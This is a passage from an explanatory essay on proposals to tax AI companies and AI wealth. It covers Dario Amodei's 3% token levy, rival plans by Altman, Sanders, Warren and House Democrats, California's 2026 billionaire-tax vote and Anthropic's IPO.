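This is a good objection to taxes that people must pay in cash on shares they can't sell. It doesn't apply to a tax on AI companies' revenue, or to a tax that companies pay in new shares, as in Altman's 2021 plan, whose drafts Hoffman also reviewed. Hoffman's complaint is about design, and Amodei, who also called the California measure poorly designed, seems to agree with at least part of it.

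### Who has offered to pay?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he was "perfectly fine" with California's billionaire tax, explaining that Nvidia is in Silicon Valley because the talent is there. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the co-founders of Google, had meanwhile moved some of their investment companies out of the state. Huang didn't campaign for the tax or give a moral reason for it, but he accepted a specific bill and rate that would apply to him. Amodei's remarks on taxing AI fortunes in the January essay don't go that far.

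*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens. That is more than three times Amodei's rate, but it would probably be a smaller sacrifice, because DuckDuckGo is a search company that is adding AI features, while Anthropic makes its money by selling tokens. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has called for taxes on both tokens and robots. He argues that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", because employers pay tax on wages.

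Amodei's 3% levy would cost his own company money every year, and he said so when he suggested it. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have cost a company of OpenAI's present size far more, but it was meant for large companies in general, and OpenAI was small and private at the time.

### What sets Amodei apart

Amodei's willingness to tax AI companies in particular is the least unusual part of his position. OpenAI's list includes taxes on AI-driven returns, and Weinberg and Gates support taxing tokens. Musk's proposal for checks and Bezos's proposal for a tax cut include no such tax.

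Amodei's moral claim, that extreme inequality can itself justify a heavier tax, is rarer. Altman also appealed to fairness in 2021, writing that everyone should have a reasonable chance to get what they need for the life they want. But he considered some inequality "critical" and promised "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". His argument would give no reason to object to a trillionaire if every citizen received enough from the fund. OpenAI comes closer to Amodei's view in the blueprint, where it writes that it will have failed if AI benefits only a few while most people lack agency and access to opportunity.

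Amodei's appeal to other billionaires, that they should support a good tax now or get a bad one later, has no close equivalent in these proposals. Altman also made a pragmatic argument, but to politicians, telling them that the plan would make them "enormously popular". Bezos addressed the same fear of an angry public but drew the opposite conclusion. In the CNBC interview, he said that people who don't know how to solve a problem "create a villain" and blame them.

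## How did journalists, critics and lawmakers respond?

Journalists often presented Amodei's conditional ideas as firm proposals. Fortune ran an Associated Press article under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (2026), although Anthropic had written that it wasn't ready to advocate specific taxes. The headline also omits Amodei's condition, a permanent fall in the demand for labor, and his alternative of a higher capital gains tax. The article includes both.

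The word "floats" is about right in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), but the article's first sentence describes Amodei as calling on governments to tax AI companies, and the condition appears only in the third paragraph.

The newsletter AI Weekly made a worse mistake when it suggested that Amodei supported a proposed billionaire tax in California, in a summary headed "Amodei Backs AI Wealth Tax as California Ballot Nears". The summary drew on an Axios article that quoted the January essay's appeal to billionaires and, several paragraphs later, described the campaign for the California tax. Axios didn't report that Amodei supported that tax, which he had called "poorly designed" but "a great start". The summary also tied the tax to job losses from AI, although the campaign's backers wanted the money for health care, education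 and food assistance.

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) makes a subtler mistake. It cites Amodei as an example of someone in tech who backs "a new tax on the technology", then quotes his moral and pragmatic arguments from January. Those arguments were for taxing extreme wealth, and Amodei left open whether the tax should fall on AI companies.

### Vagueness, hype and power

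Two days after the June essay, the climate reporter Kate Aronoff attacked it in a New Republic article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. She thought Amodei's ideas sounded nice enough but had little chance while Donald Trump was president and tech money was pouring into politics. According to the article's subheading, Amodei wants what all CEOs want, "to write his own rules".

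Aronoff criticized Amodei's whole plan for regulating AI, but part of her complaint applies well to tax. Supporting a "good" tax without a rate or a bill commits Amodei to very little, because he could oppose every actual tax as badly designed without contradicting himself. In his defense, he did once name a rate. And if he had drafted a full tax on his own industry, critics would have had even more reason to accuse him of writing his own rules. He could avoid both complaints by endorsing a bill someone else wrote.

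Another criticism is that talk of mass job loss advertises the product. Employers who hear that AI could displace half of entry-level office workers can also infer how much they might save on wages. Amodei wrote in June that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt. Asking the government to tax a product would also be a strange way to advertise it. But most of the taxes Amodei has discussed depend on AI putting many people out of work, so his company would pay little if the product disappoints.

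A forecast that helps sales can still be true, so the evidence matters more than the motive. In late May, Sam Altman said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, and Alex Muresianu of the center-right Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the most dire predictions "haven't really materialized". US unemployment was 4.3% at the time, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in jobs. But Amodei's forecast was for one to five years, and most of that time has not yet passed.

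Tax Research UK, a British blog, focused more on who owns AI. Its response to the January essay argues that AI will deepen inequality and undermine democratic control if it develops mainly as a private asset. The blog calls for public computing infrastructure, public management of data and democratic oversight. It doesn't discuss Amodei's passage on tax, which is consistent with its argument, since taxes and philanthropy both leave AI's owners in charge of the technology.

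The best reply is that public ownership can concentrate power too. Amodei warns in the January essay about governments using AI to repress their own people, and a government that owned the computing infrastructure could do that more easily. A tax doesn't give officials control of the models, but it doesn't give citizens control either, so the objection is still a reason to do more than tax.

### From a blog post to a bill

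Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of universal basic income. In early 2026, he recalled in *Tax the Bots* that he had told CNBC the US should stop taxing labor and "take the advice of Dario Amodei" by taxing AI instead. He asked why legislators didn't act when an AI company was "literally asking for it", and pointed to the $185 million the AI lobby had collected.

Amodei had suggested the 3% token tax in May 2025 as a response to mass unemployment, but Yang presented it as something Amodei had been urging in recent weeks. Yang also gave it a different purpose, arguing that governments should tax what they want less of. A 3% levy couldn't replace taxes on labor any time soon. Federal payroll taxes raise about $1.7 trillion a year, and the levy would match that only if annual AI revenue reached about $57 trillion, close to the $60 trillion at which Amodei values all human labor.

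In May 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. She wanted to spend the money on health care, education and guaranteed jobs. An energy tax is hard to avoid because meters record electricity use. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would owe about $88 million at a hypothetical rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour. But a meter measures only how much electricity the computers use, not whether they are running an AI model or storing family photos.

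In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* describes his proposal for a one-time tax, paid in shares, on every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Each company would give a new sovereign wealth fund half of its AI business and half of any shares it issued later. The fund would pay Americans a dividend of 5% a year.

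Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion at the November offering price. A 5% dividend on that would be about $140 per US adult each year. The total, $37.5 billion, is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 pace, and Axios pointed out that the fund couldn't sell shares to raise the money. Axios also noted that the plan covers data centers and robotics, so it would include companies such as Amazon and Nvidia and might hurt the pension funds that own them. Because the shares carry votes, the plan meets the objection that taxes leave power where it is, but it gives much of that power to the federal government.

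The proposal closest to Amodei's is a token tax bill that three House Democrats, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, introduced in the summer of 2026. Osmonbekov reported that the bill would make major AI companies pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. If unemployment passed 5%, the rates would automatically rise with it.

The 2% rate would apply only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if the company gave many tokens away or sold them cheaply to an affiliate, which the sponsors probably wanted to guard against. Most companies would presumably pay the 3% rate Amodei had suggested. But they would pay it immediately, while Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework proposes no new taxes until unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction,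 child care and elder care.

Yang credited Amodei by name. In the coverage of the congressional plans, the journalists themselves made the connection to Amodei. Osmonbekov recalled his 3% idea in her story on the bill, and Roll Call quoted his January essay in its survey of Democratic proposals. Warren cited Silicon Valley's own warnings of a "permanent underclass", according to Axios.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership. That does not mean they opposed the bill. But someone else had written it, using the rate Amodei had suggested, and a public endorsement would have answered the charge of vagueness.

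### Would a tax slow AI down?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objected to taxing AI at all. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he told Roll Call, adding that he didn't want it to go to China.

Whether AI would go elsewhere depends on the tax. A company can avoid a tax on American data centers by building them abroad, but not a tax on sales to American customers, which applies wherever the model runs. Yang added that the last dollar spent won't decide the competition with China, and that the two countries' AI industries are already separating. Rounds's argument about speed is stronger, since a company that pays a levy has less left to invest, though at 3% the effect would probably be small.

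Republicans were divided on taxing AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push "not bad". Muresianu preferred reforms that would be sound whatever AI does to the job market, and Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center said the progressive plans made sense only if AI turned out to be a very broad disruption. Their objection is a good argument against a large permanent tax passed now, but a weaker one against a tax that starts small and rises only if unemployment does.

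### California's vote on billionaires

On November 3, 2026, California voters considered Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on January 1 a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care. A health workers' union sponsored the measure to make up for federal spending cuts. David Gamage helped draft it, and Anthropic had published his ideas for taxing companies a year earlier.

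An Anthropic founder living in California would have owed about $185 million in tax based on Forbes's January estimate, or about $1 billion at the November share price. The pledge to give away 80% would not have changed the tax on shares the founder still owned.

Economists disagreed about whether the state would gain. According to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026), the union expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. A Hoover Institution paper estimated that it would raise about $30 billion, and that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off after accounting for the income tax lost as billionaires left. Research co-written by one of the measure's drafters found that California's billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. If all of them left, the lost income tax would take about nine years to cancel out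 $30 billion in revenue and 31 years to cancel out $100 billion.

Voters rejected the measure by 5,789,026 to 5,159,356, or 52.9% to 47.1%, in the state's count on November 9. Hong (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat the tax and promote two countermeasures, while supporters gave $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million to the opposition. Someone worth $200 billion would have owed $10 billion under the tax, so even a donation that large could save money. Fortune (2026) also named the investors Peter Thiel and John Doerr and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen as opposition donors. None of these four donors works for Anthropic.

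Proposition 42, one of the countermeasures, matters more for the future. It bans new state taxes on personal property, including business interests, intellectual property and financial assets, as well as many retroactive taxes, according to the official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. The Associated Press said on November 13 that the measure was set to pass, leading by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted, quoted in Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

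Supporters of the ban advertised it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, but billionaires supplied $159 million of the funding. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, pointed out that the ban also stops Democrats who disliked the design of Proposition 40 from trying a better one. California can probably still tax AI companies' revenue, but whether it can still tax capital gains is less certain. Wallace (2026), in *Sergey Brin’s $102 million helped sink California’s billionaire tax*, reported that critics feared the ban could cover those too. The ban does not affect federal taxes.

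The result in California fits poorly with Amodei's warning that billionaires who don't support a good tax will inevitably get a bad one. Billionaires there spent heavily and got no tax, plus a ban on most future versions. Governor Gavin Newsom had warned in May that "the pitchforks [are] here", much as Amodei warned of a mob, but Newsom opposed Proposition 40 and endorsed Proposition 42. He wants a national minimum tax on the very rich instead.

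Amodei could reply that the campaign for the tax isn't over. More than five million people voted for it even though its opponents had eleven times as much money, and its backers have vowed to keep pushing. But they would now have to amend the state constitution first.

In October, Meta disclosed a deal that would let its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pay the tax without losing control of the company. He promised to stay in California for eight years and would receive non-voting shares that he could sell to cover the tax. Such a deal avoids a standard objection to wealth taxes, that they force founders to give up their companies, at least for founders whose boards are willing.

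### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic went public on November 19, sixteen days after the vote. It sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). That is about 80 times what a 3% token tax would cost the company in a year at its early 2026 revenue, so it is hard to argue that the tax would have left it short of money to invest.

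The shares closed their first day at $97.17. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) valued the company at $1.75 trillion by then, consistent with a 17% rise from about $1.5 trillion. Cameron gave a lower figure, $1.27 trillion, perhaps because it excludes some shares.

Employees held stock options and other awards worth more than $270 billion at the closing price. Cameron cited estimates that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees had become millionaires on paper, and that about 600 early employees held more than $100 million each.

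Existing US tax law is harsher on these employees than on the founders. It generally taxes stock awards as ordinary income when employees receive the shares. Someone who used ordinary options to buy 100,000 shares at the average price of $2.91 would have gained about $9.4 million at the closing price, and would owe about $3.5 million at the top federal rate of 37%. Founders owe nothing on their early shares until they sell, so Anthropic's engineers would pay a higher income tax long before Amodei did.

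Going public also makes it harder for Amodei to support a tax on his own company because, as Huamani noted, shareholders now press Anthropic for profits. A company that keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit would lose a tenth of that profit to a 3% revenue tax, unless it raised its prices. Some of that loss would now fall on public shareholders, whereas in May 2025 most of it would have fallen on founders, employees and private investors.
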